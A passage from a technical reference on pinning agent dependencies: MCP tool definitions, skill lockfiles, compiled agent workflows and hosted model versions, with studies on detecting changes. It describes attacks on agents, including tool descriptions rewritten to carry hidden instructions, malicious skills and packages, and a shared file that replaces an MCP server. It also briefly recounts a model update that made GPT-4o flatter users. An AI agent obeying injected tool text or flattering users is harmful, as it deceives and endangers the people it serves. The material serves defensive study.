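If clients did ask after every change, users would have a lot to approve. Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each release with the previous one in their sample. They counted how many approvals each of four rules would have required for tools that already existed.

| When the client asks again | Approvals | Changes it accepts without asking |
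|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | None |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | New descriptions |
| The new schema may allow something the old one did not | 645 | New descriptions, stricter schemas |
| Calls that used to work might now fail | 617 | New descriptions, added optional arguments such as `shell` |

Of the 2,004 approvals under the strictest rule, 807 were for changes to the description or title only. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* also notes from practice that when a maintainer rewords three descriptions in an ordinary update, the hashes change just as they would in an attack.

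Ameur and colleagues propose the third rule. It prompts about a third as often as the strictest rule and still catches the `shell` argument. But it ignores descriptions, so it would not have flagged the new text in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. Adding the 807 description and title changes would bring its total to at least about 1,450 prompts, which is most of the strictest rule's total.

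The burden also depends on the server. For the protocol's official reference servers, the strictest rule required 109 approvals over 337 updates, or about one for every three updates. For popular third-party servers, it required 1,895 approvals over 228 updates, or about eight per update. A reviewer could handle many of these together. For example, a server for automating mobile phones added the same two arguments to 37 tools, which a reviewer could read as a single change.

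The releases also added 907 tools. These have no stored hash, so a client that checks only for changed hashes would let them through. The client should block any tool that isn't on the approved list, even if it comes from a server the team already uses. This rule can cause problems with servers that add tools on purpose. A Cursor forum thread, *MCP*, describes servers that offer only a login tool at first and add the user's tools after login. The team would have to record the approved list after logging in, because otherwise the agent could use only the login tool.

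### The postmark-mcp case

The best-known malicious MCP server did its damage through its code. Postmark, an email-sending service, publishes an MCP server on GitHub. Somebody else copied it and published the copy on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025, introduced the malicious code. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) records that this version stole email by BCC, which sends a hidden copy to another address. The attack took one added line of code, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*.

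The security company Koi discovered the change when its monitoring system flagged the new version. Koi reported 1,500 downloads of the package a week, while ThaiCERT reported a total of just over 1,643. The figures are hard to reconcile unless nearly all the downloads happened in about a week, and neither shows how many people sent email through the malicious version. The developer later deleted the package from npm.

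None of these reports mentions a change to a tool's description. If the descriptions stayed the same, a definition hash would have matched while the server copied every message. Pinning to version 1.0.15 would have kept the malicious line out, but the team would still have been using an impostor's package. A cooldown might not have been long enough, since a seven-day wait would have ended before OSV published its record nine days after the release.

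No public report appears to confirm an attack on real users through a changed tool description. PolicyLayer says the WhatsApp experiment was research and did not compromise anyone. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 registry servers for descriptions with hidden instructions and found none. But the scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, which weakens this evidence. It would also have missed disguised wording, and a hosted server can send a description that isn't in its published code.

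Definition pinning is a precaution against an attack that researchers have demonstrated, but the known theft happened through an ordinary package update.

### Local and hosted servers

The triage agent's local MCP server runs from a package, so the team can pin both the package and the tool definitions. The definitions should then normally change only when the team updates the package, and a reviewer can look at the new descriptions and code together. If a definition changes without an update, the team has good reason to stop the job and investigate.

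For the hosted documentation server, the team can pin only the definitions. The operator can replace the code at any time without changing the descriptions. The server can also move. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one published version had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were surely routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover.

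| What changes | Pinned package (local server) | Definition hash |
|---|---|---|
| A new release has a different description | Old release stays in use | Mismatch |
| The same program sends a different description on its second launch | No protection | Mismatch |
| A new release has different code but the same description | Old release stays in use | Match |
| A hosted server's operator changes the code but not the description | Not available | Match |

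*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that a signature on a local server's package proves who published the release but not what the code does with the data it receives. A hidden routine has the same valid signature as the code around it. Signing the tool definitions has a similar limit, since a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious description. ETDI therefore combines signatures with version numbers and requires a new approval for every version.

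A matching hash also doesn't mean that the description was ever accurate. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines servers whose code does not match their descriptions, and recommends that clients check for mismatches before offering a tool to the model. As with pinned code, a malicious description stays in place once the team has approved it.

#### Testing what the tool does

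A client can also partly pin a tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs, resends some of those inputs later, and compares the answers. It ignores details expected to vary, such as timestamps.

They used it to follow 59 tools from 16 published servers for eleven weeks, with the server versions pinned. The answers from seven tools still changed, three of them after a reinstall of the same versions. A reinstall can bring in newer dependencies, which may explain those three. A tool that gets its data from an outside service can also change whenever the service does. In a separate agent test, checking the tools' answers reduced the number of tasks affected by replaced tools from 15 of 16 to 9. Two replaced tools always passed the check because none of the test inputs triggered the difference.

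The triage agent's tools would be awkward to test this way. Answers from the documentation search should change whenever the documentation does, so the team would need questions whose answers rarely change. Testing a tool that labels issues would label real issues unless the team set up a separate repository. Chen and colleagues note that their method cannot detect a tool that steals data while giving the usual answers. A server like postmark-mcp, which sent each email as requested but also copied it to somebody else, could pass these tests.

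## Can prompts and skills have a lockfile?

Prompts and skills are text, so a team can pin them with a hash, just as it can pin a tool description. The triage agent's prompt file and copied skill are already in the team's repository, so a commit hash pins the prompt and every file in the skill. A reviewer can also compare two versions line by line.

The things the text refers to are harder to pin than the text itself. A skill can contain instructions in ordinary English for an agent to use another skill, read a web page or install a package. Package managers only read lists of dependencies, so they don't record a version or a hash for any of these references.

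### Dependencies written as prose

The main file of a skill is `SKILL.md`. It starts with front matter, a short block of settings, and continues with the instructions. Suppose the triage skill's instructions include these four sentences:

| Sentence in the skill | What the agent then depends on |
|---|---|
| Use the code-search skill to find the relevant file. | Another skill, and whatever that skill uses |
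| Run `npx example-stats` to see how often the error occurs. | An npm package and its dependencies |
| Follow the label guide at docs.example.com/labels. | A web page |
| Ask the documentation server if you are unsure. | A hosted MCP server |

All four can change while the triage skill's own files, and therefore its hash, stay the same.

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured how common such references are. They downloaded about 1.43 million skills listed on June 6, 2026 by SkillsMP, an index of public skills on GitHub. Their analysis tool searches each skill's front matter, instructions and scripts for signs of dependencies and tries to separate real requirements from examples. It then repeats the search on every skill it identifies as a dependency.

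Of the skills studied, 36.6% depended on at least one other skill, package or outside service, but only 1.4% had a front matter field that could declare a dependency. Services were the most common dependency (22.3% of skills), followed by packages (15.5%) and other skills (8.9%).

In a test on 500 hand-labelled skills, the tool found 98% of the labelled dependencies, and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct. Of five existing SBOM generators, the most thorough found only 66% of the packages, and none could look for skills or services. The researchers chose the 500 skills to include plenty of dependencies. Most skills in the full collection have none, so a larger share of the tool's reports there could be wrong, and the 36.6% figure may be somewhat high.

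A skill's name doesn't identify it either. Jia and colleagues found that 58.7% of skills shared their name with at least one other, and the contents nearly always differed. "Use the code-search skill" can therefore refer to different skills on different machines. Only 20.1% of skills declared a version. Jia and colleagues also cite a complaint from Claude Code users that copying a skill loses the record of its original repository, path and version. The triage team could avoid this by recording all three in the commit that adds the skill.

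Copying a skill's folder may not bring all the files. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examined 549 skills from repositories published by Anthropic and OpenAI. In 67 of them, the instructions linked to files in the same repository but outside the skill's folder. Of the 526 skills that came with extra files, only 21 named all of those files in `SKILL.md`, so a list compiled from the instructions alone would usually be incomplete.

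### Packages that arrive through other skills

When one skill uses another, it also takes on that skill's packages. Among the skills with dependencies in Jia and colleagues' data, 22.4% got all their packages this way. An extreme example is `windows-95-web-designer`, which lists three other skills and no packages but ends up with 1,754. The median skill, by contrast, had half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones.

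Reviewing only the first skill can therefore miss a problem in the skills it depends on. The researchers found 194 skills that matched or depended on skills whose names had appeared in public reports of malware. For 26 of them, the match was only in a dependency. They confirmed some cases by hand, including copies of a known malicious skill, clawhub1, that were still in a public repository.

Jia and colleagues recommend that skills declare the type, source and version of each dependency, and that developers keep a record like a lockfile. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) had proposed something similar for whole agents, with a registry that checks the declarations when somebody publishes an agent.

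### SkillFortify's lockfile

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, an open-source tool that writes a lockfile called `skill-lock.json`. For the triage skill, part of it might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "lockfile_version": "1.0.0",
  "generated_at": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "generated_by": "skillfortify 0.1.0",
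  "skills": {
    "issue-triage": {
      "version": "1.0.0",
      "format": "claude",
      "hash": "sha256:7be2...",
      "capabilities": ["read_local"],
      "trust_score": 0.48,
      "dependencies": {"code-search": "2.0.0"},
      "analysis": {"status": "clean", "findings_count": 0}
    }
  },
  "integrity": "sha256:51d0..."
}
```

The `capabilities` field lists the skill's declared access requirements, and `analysis` records the result of SkillFortify's security scan. By default, the tool won't lock a skill whose scan result is "critical". At installation, it hashes the skill again and compares the result with `hash`.

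The `integrity` field is a hash of the whole `skills` section. It reveals accidental damage, but it is not a signature, so someone who deliberately edits an entry can recompute it. The format also covers MCP servers, but for a server, SkillFortify reads the configuration file that launches it. If that file starts a package at "latest", the file's hash stays the same when the package changes.

#### Choosing the versions

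SkillFortify treats choosing versions as a logic problem. Each version of each skill gets a variable that is true if the tool installs that version. A skill can have at most one version installed, every requested skill and its dependencies must be present, conflicting versions can't be installed together, and no installed version may need a capability that the team's policy forbids.

Suppose issue-triage 1.0.0 needs code-search 2.0.0 or later. Versions 1.4.0, 2.0.0 and 2.1.0 of code-search exist, but 2.1.0 needs network access, which the team doesn't allow. Writing T for the triage skill and C for code-search, the rules include:

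- T1.0.0 (the team asked for it)
- not T1.0.0, or C2.0.0, or C2.1.0 (the dependency)
- not C2.1.0 (the policy)
- not C1.4.0, or not C2.0.0 (one version only)

The only solution is T1.0.0 with C2.0.0. Bhardwaj proves that the rules have a solution exactly when an acceptable installation exists, so if the solver finds no solution, the team knows it has to change a requirement or the policy. The solver took a median of 27 milliseconds on an artificial set of 1,000 skills.

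But the solver needs versions and dependencies as structured data, and most public skills don't provide them. It would miss the triage skill's dependency on code-search, which is written as a sentence. It also rejects circular dependencies, where two skills depend on each other. Jia and colleagues found at least one cycle among the dependencies of 30.4% of the skills that had dependencies, so SkillFortify could not lock many skills even if every dependency were declared.

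#### What the trust score means

The trust score combines four ratings between 0 and 1, for the skill's provenance (who published it and whether they signed it), its scan result, its use by others and its security history:

score = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × scan + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

SkillFortify then multiplies a skill's score by the lowest score among its direct and indirect dependencies. If the triage skill scores 0.80 and its lowest-scoring dependency, code-search, scores 0.60, the result is 0.48. SkillFortify labels scores of 0.25 or higher "signed", 0.50 or higher "community verified", and 0.75 or higher "formally verified".

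These labels can mislead. A new skill with an anonymous author and no users scores 0 for provenance and community. If its scan finds nothing and the lack of past incidents counts as a clean history, its total is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which earns it the label "community verified". A team that relies on the score should look at the four ratings separately.

The score also halves about every 69 days unless the author updates the skill. This makes sense for code that needs security fixes, but less sense for a page of labelling advice that needs no further changes. An update removes the penalty immediately, whereas a cooldown assumes that new releases are riskier than older ones.

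#### What Bhardwaj tested

Bhardwaj mainly tested the scanner, using 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. SkillFortify detected 250 of the 270 malicious skills and flagged none of the harmless ones. Bhardwaj says real skills would be a harder test because they often run commands and use the network, while the harmless skills in the test were generated to contain nothing suspicious. The scanner missed all eight cases of dependency confusion because it can't detect a clashing name without a list of legitimate ones.

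Bhardwaj generated a lockfile twice for each of ten sets of skills, and the two files were identical every time. This shows that the solver makes repeatable choices. But a match between whole files is puzzling, because each must contain the time it was created. Whether the lockfile would have stopped an attack on a real project remains untested.

### Checking the dependencies again before an action

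Even a complete lockfile is less useful if something changes after the agent loads the skill. Zhu and Wang give the example of a skill that a user has approved to pay one supplier. The skill's own files stay the same, but it uses a helper skill whose version isn't pinned. An update to the helper changes the recipient, and the old approval now covers a payment that the user never agreed to.

Their design, ClosureBound, attaches the approval to the skill's closure, meaning the skill together with everything it depends on:

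1. **List the closure.** Starting from the skill, a program follows every reference to instructions, files, packages, other skills, tools, models and services. It stops if it can't resolve one to an exact version.
2. **Compute one hash for all of it.** The program hashes each part and each link between parts, then combines the results into a root hash. It includes the links because a package that runs only inside a restricted helper poses a different risk from the same package called directly. Skills that refer to each other in a circle go into one group, so cycles are not a problem here.
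3. **Record the approval.** The approval contains the root hash, the permitted effects (such as one payment of up to $500 to a named supplier) and an expiry date.
4. **Reserve the action.** When the agent asks to act, a monitor checks the request and issues a reservation that works only once.
5. **Check everything again.** Immediately before the effect occurs, the monitor lists the closure again, recomputes the root hash and examines the actual request.

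If *R* is the root hash, *e* the effect and *A* the set of permitted effects, the last step requires at least that

*R*(now) = *R*(approved), and *e* is in both *A*(approved) and *A*(now).

An update to any relevant dependency changes the root hash and requires a new approval. The monitor also translates each request into a standard description of its effect, so a payment made through a browser has to meet the same limits as one made through the bank's API. It rejects requests it can't translate.

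#### How Zhu and Wang tested it

They wrote 40 artificial cases, 32 of them unsafe, and ran them through ClosureBound and five versions with some checks removed.

| What the version checks | Unsafe cases allowed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Only the skill's description of itself | 32 |
| The skill's own identity | 26 |
| The full closure, when the skill loads | 20 |
| The effect, just before it occurs | 16 |
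| The closure and the effect, at the reservation | 8 |
| The closure and the effect, again just before it occurs | 0 |

The full version also allowed or stopped all eight harmless cases as intended. Zhu and Wang searched all 84,608 states that a small model of the system could reach and found no violation of their safety rules.

The table shows what each check is for, but the numbers are not estimates of how many real attacks it would stop. The same researchers wrote the cases and the program, and each weaker version failed because they removed the check that a case needed. They did not connect ClosureBound to a real agent or payment service, and they have not released the program.

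ClosureBound's proofs also assume that the monitor has a complete list of relevant dependencies, which is hard to achieve when a skill names its dependencies in prose. ClosureBound could therefore check everything on its list and still miss a dependency. It also cannot detect new code behind a hosted service that looks unchanged.

The triage agent from the start of this reference would not qualify for approval under these rules, because its model alias and its MCP server at "latest" are not exact versions. Even after pinning both, the team would have to renew the approval after every relevant update. For a skill with 1,754 packages, that could be daily work. Zhu and Wang suggest letting a policy approve some version ranges in advance. This would reduce the work, but the team would be trusting releases that nobody has reviewed yet.

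### How GitHub Agentic Workflows compiles a prompt

GitHub Agentic Workflows already pins part of an agent's configuration. As GitHub describes it, the author writes a Markdown file. The front matter sets the triggers, permissions, tools and AI engine, and the body contains the agent's instructions. The command `gh aw compile` turns this file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow whose filename ends in `.lock.yml`.

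This file is the workflow that runs, not just a list of versions as its name suggests. The compiler looks up a commit hash for each action and writes it into the workflow. It also saves the hashes in a second file, `.github/aw/actions-lock.json`, so that later compilations reuse them. According to GitHub's *Compilation Process*, one of the project's own actions may occasionally appear under a tag such as `v0` when the compiler can't look up its hash.

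That guide describes pinning only for actions. Local MCP servers run in containers, so a team that wants to pin those too should check that the compiled workflow refers to each image by digest (the hash of its contents) rather than by tag.

#### The instructions are not locked

The agent's instructions come from the Markdown file at run time, so an author can edit them without recompiling, and the next run uses the new text. The compiled workflow contains a copy of the original prompt, so someone who reviews only the compiled file may read outdated instructions.

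The compiler's change detection doesn't cover the instructions either. GitHub's *Glossary* describes a hash used to detect changes and tampering, which covers the front matter, including that of imported files, but not the Markdown body. If somebody changes "add a label" to "close the issue" in the body, the hash stays the same. Git still records the edit, so the team should require a review for changes to the Markdown file as well as the compiled one.

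| Part | When the system fixes it | What can change it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | At compilation | Updating the saved hashes and compiling again |
| Tools and permissions | At compilation | Editing the front matter and compiling again |
| Model alias | At compilation | Compiling again, even from the same source |
| Instructions | At each run | Editing the Markdown body |
| Text included from other files | At each run | Editing those files |

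The model alias is the least obvious of these. The compiler replaces a name such as "sonnet" with the best matching model then available. Later runs keep the resolved name, but recompiling the unchanged source file a month later may select a newer model. The team should therefore check for a changed model name whenever it reviews a recompiled workflow, even one recompiled only to update an action. If the front matter doesn't name a model, the team shouldn't assume that compilation has fixed one.

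Imported files need the same care. If an imported file defines an MCP server with the same name as one in the main workflow, the imported definition overrides the main one. The author of a shared file could therefore replace the triage agent's documentation server the next time the team compiles. Authors can also include text from other files in the instructions at run time. If they mark a file as optional and it is missing, the system skips it without an error. If the team kept a rule such as "never close an issue" in an optional file, deleting the file would silently remove the rule.

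Two runs from the same commit can receive different instructions. An experiment setting lets authors supply several versions of a phrase, and the system alternates between them. Each run saves the complete prompt in `prompt.txt`, so the team can still check what the agent received.

### Does the same text produce the same behaviour?

One objection is that fixing the text doesn't fix what the agent does, because a model interprets the text. Steinder and Franke (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, without measuring it, that identical inputs give an agent a range of possible behaviours instead of one fixed output. Bhardwaj also accepts this point, and SkillFortify's guarantees exclude anything that depends on how a model interprets a skill's instructions.

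The objection is right about behaviour, but pinning the text still helps a team find the cause of a change. Suppose the triage agent labels a certain issue "bug" in 90% of runs and "question" in the other 10%. Two independent runs will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even if nothing has changed. But if the team runs the issue 100 times this month and 100 times next month, and "question" rises from 10 runs to 40, chance is not a plausible explanation. If the prompt and skill are pinned, the team can rule out an edit to either and look at the model, the tools and the other inputs. Without the pin, it would first have to work out which text each run used.

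As with tool descriptions, somebody still has to read each edit. A reviewer who compares the old and new versions can spot that an edit removed "not" from "do not close issues", but the effect of a subtler rewording may show up only in repeated tests.

The objection is more serious for dependencies. If a skill contains the instruction "use a suitable tool to read the PDF", the agent may install one package today and another tomorrow, or invent a package name. No program can list these packages in advance, because the instruction doesn't specify them. The team can rewrite the instruction to name one package, add that package to a lockfile and block any other installation.

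## Does a dated model name always reach the same model?

If the triage agent starts labeling issues differently while its prompt and skill stay the same, the team will suspect the model. The team can replace the model alias with a snapshot name, but it can't hash the model to check for changes, because the model runs on the provider's computers. It has to rely on the provider, which usually keeps the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) fixed but keeps changing the software, filters and hardware around them. Google has also pointed a dated name at a newer model.

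### What the providers promise

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it releases new versions under new IDs. Before the 4.6 generation, these IDs ended in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the newest dated snapshot. Anthropic has since dropped the date, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. A reviewer therefore can't tell from an undated name alone whether it is a pin.

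The names of OpenAI's newest models have no dates either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent, but the only snapshot it lists is `gpt-6-astra`, the model's ordinary name. OpenAI also offers `chat-latest`, which points to the model used in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Changelog*, it changed which model that name points to on October 7, 2026 and again on November 24. For consistent behaviour, OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends pinned versions and evals, which test the model on the team's own tasks.

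Google makes the weakest promise, saying only that stable models "usually don't change" in its list of models for developers. Names ending in "latest" switch to a new model with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes similar aliases that always point to the newest stable model.

| Provider | Names that move | Names that should stay |
|---|---|---|
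| Anthropic | `claude-sonnet-4-5` | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, `claude-sonnet-4-6` |
| OpenAI | `chat-latest`, `gpt-4o` | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, `gpt-6-astra` |
| Google | `gemini-flash-latest` | `gemini-3.5-flash` |

Names for preview models are less reliable, even with a date. In May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* announced that the 03-25 preview name now pointed to the 05-06 preview, so developers would get the improved model without changing anything. For a team that had chosen the March version on purpose, this was like a moved Git tag. The May name was later redirected too. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer complained that the answers had become less detailed and less correct, and asked whether the name now led to another model. A reply confirmed that it led to `gemini-2.5-pro`.

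### What else is behind the name

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a hosted model as a configuration the provider assembles for each request. Besides the weights, it can include hidden system prompts, document search, misuse filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. The provider may also send users in different regions or on different price plans to different configurations under the same model name.

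Anthropic's promise of a fixed configuration does not cover its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic, which the company says can all change. It says these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and are the most likely cause when a previously stable model ID behaves unexpectedly. For instance, a stricter classifier might make the triage agent refuse an issue that quotes malicious code, even though the model's weights have not changed.

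Hardware and serving software can affect answers too. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, the same request can produce slightly different probabilities depending on how many other requests are in the batch. This usually makes no visible difference, but it can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

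#### Documented changes

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and it withdrew the update within four days. The name GPT-4o stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Their point is fair for the generic name, but the case does not show that any dated snapshot changed.

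In September 2025, Anthropic published a report on bugs that had made Claude's answers worse that year. These bugs are closer to the triage team's problem because they arose in the infrastructure around the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. One cause was a routing error that sent requests to misconfigured servers. Anthropic itself had not noticed the change, so an honest promise to keep the model fixed would not have prevented it.

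OpenAI reported a smaller case on September 25, 2026, three days after it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A bug in the service's image encoding had weakened both models' understanding of images. OpenAI fixed the bug without changing either model's name and advised customers who send images to rerun their evals. If the triage agent had been reading screenshots in bug reports, its labels could have changed that day without any change to the model name or the team's repository.

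Hidden system prompts have also changed, including in three 2025 incidents that affected users of Grok on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two separately dated versions of GPT-4, from March and June of that year. People often cite it as proof that models drift, but it does not show a change behind a pinned name. Its most famous result was a collapse in GPT-4's score on recognising prime numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version tended to answer that any number was prime and the June version that it was not, so the score fell although neither version was really checking.

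### How often does the serving setup change?

OpenAI used to give developers a way to check for such changes. Its Chat Completions interface returns a `system_fingerprint` field with each answer. OpenAI says this field identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and it advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They tested six model names, four of them dated, and measured each 116 times. For each measurement, they sent the same prompt 100 times with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely word. All requests came from one account at one network address, so differences in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

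| Model name, steadiest first | Share of answers with the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 19% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 15% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7% | 223 |

Even for the steadiest name, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, two requests picked at random from the two months would have had different fingerprints at least 81% of the time. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint field is not a stable reference for any of the six names, and that a dated name does not identify a single, consistent serving configuration.

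The fingerprints follow a pattern, though. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot, the one it pointed to at the time according to OpenAI's documentation. The snapshots from May and November 2024 shared no values with any other name. This fits a service in which each snapshot has its own pool of server configurations, which OpenAI keeps changing.

The study did not test whether answers differed between fingerprints. Ristea and Mavroudis define a reference as unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations. OpenAI has not published exactly what makes the fingerprint change, so some of the 129 values for the August snapshot could reflect only a new version of the server software.

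OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field, and its newer Responses interface doesn't return it. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through that interface. A triage agent that uses GPT-6 Astra therefore gets no fingerprint, and the team has to look for changes in the agent's answers instead.

### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to do this. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These log-probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token, because they can shift slightly while the token stays the same.

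The method needs only a one-letter prompt, "x", and one token of output:

1. Send the prompt *N* times and record the log-probabilities of the top tokens.
2. Do the same again later. If a token is missing from one answer's list, use the lowest log-probability on that list in its place.
3. Calculate each token's average for both occasions.
4. Calculate the average distance between the two sets of averages.

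If *aᵢ* is the average log-probability of token *i* on the first occasion, *bᵢ* its average on the second, and *n* the number of different tokens, then the distance is

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*aₙ* − *bₙ*|) / *n*.

Because batches and hardware vary, *S* is never exactly zero, even for an unchanged model. A permutation test estimates how large *S* would be by chance. The program pools the answers from both occasions, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of *N*, and calculates *S* for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the original. A small p-value means the two occasions probably differ.

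#### An example with two tokens

Suppose the team sends four requests on Monday and four on Tuesday, and the service returns log-probabilities for two tokens, "The" and "A". The numbers are invented.

| | Monday's four answers | Average | Tuesday's four answers | Average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.61, −0.58, −0.61 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
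| "A" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.05, −1.03, −1.06, −1.06 | −1.05 | 0.15 |

Here *S* = (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125. In ordinary probabilities, "The" fell from about 61% to 55% and "A" rose from 30% to 35%. "The" is still the most likely token, so someone who checked only temperature-0 answers would not have noticed the change.

There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two groups of four. All of Monday's values for "The" are higher than all of Tuesday's, and the reverse is true for "A", so any split that mixes the days gives a smaller distance. Only the original split and the same split with the days swapped reach 0.125, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

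#### Results on models with known changes

To test the method, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained some versions further on between 1 and 512 example conversations, and in others they removed weights or added random noise. They then compared log-probability tracking with two older approaches. One repeatedly asks the model 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares longer samples of the model's writing.

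The table shows how well each method separated changed models from unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly testing for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The advantage over the algebra questions is small and could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. The difference in cost is more than 2,000-fold. Log-probability tracking also detected smaller changes. It could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions worked only when about one in 16 was removed. All the methods struggled with LoRA, a common form of additional training that alters the model much less than full training does.

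#### Results on real services

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or roughly one for every 14 months of monitoring a single endpoint.

Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, so the groups should be compared by changes per endpoint per year. That rate was about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together, and 1.1 for the other seven providers, which host open-weight models. Downloadable weights didn't make the hosted service more stable. Each host decides which copy of the weights to run, whether to compress it to save money, and what software to use.

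The study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. At the overall average rate there would have been about six changes, so this is unlikely to be luck. Azure, which also sells OpenAI's models, had a suspected change on GPT-4o during the same months, so a test of one company's service may not hold for another's.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 detected changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One detected change, at Chutes, was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed.

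The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The two-token example, with an *S* of 0.125, would not have counted. The result for OpenAI is therefore stronger evidence against large changes than against small ones.

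### Why do the two studies seem to disagree?

For `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, the fingerprints took 129 different values in two months, but log-probability tracking found no change between June and December 2025. The studies cover different months, so OpenAI may have changed its servers more often in 2026. Both results could also hold for the same period, because a changed fingerprint shows that the serving setup changed, and a new setup can run the same weights and give practically the same probabilities.

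The field study also hides some variation because it compared each run of 24 hourly answers with the next 24. Suppose a provider always sends 30% of requests to one group of servers and 70% to another, and the two groups give slightly different probabilities. Both runs would contain a similar mixture, so their averages would be close, and the method would treat the remaining variation as that endpoint's normal noise. The fingerprint would still differ from request to request.

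Most plausibly, OpenAI kept the same weights behind these dated names but repeatedly changed the system that serves them. It is still unknown whether those changes ever affected an answer that mattered. Comparing a model's answers across fingerprints could show this, but neither study did so.

### Finding changes from the output alone

Log-probability tracking works only if the provider returns log-probabilities. The researchers checked 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned them. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues present B3IT, a method that needs only the output tokens.

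It relies on prompts for which two tokens are practically tied for first place, which the researchers call border inputs. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. Before choosing, the model gives each a score, and *d* is A's score minus B's. At temperature *T*, the probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

Now suppose that a small update to the model raises *d* by 0.01:

| *d* before and after | Temperature | P(A) before | P(A) after |
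|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.01 | 1 | 50% | 50.25% |
| 0 and 0.01 | 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |
| 2 and 2.01 | 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

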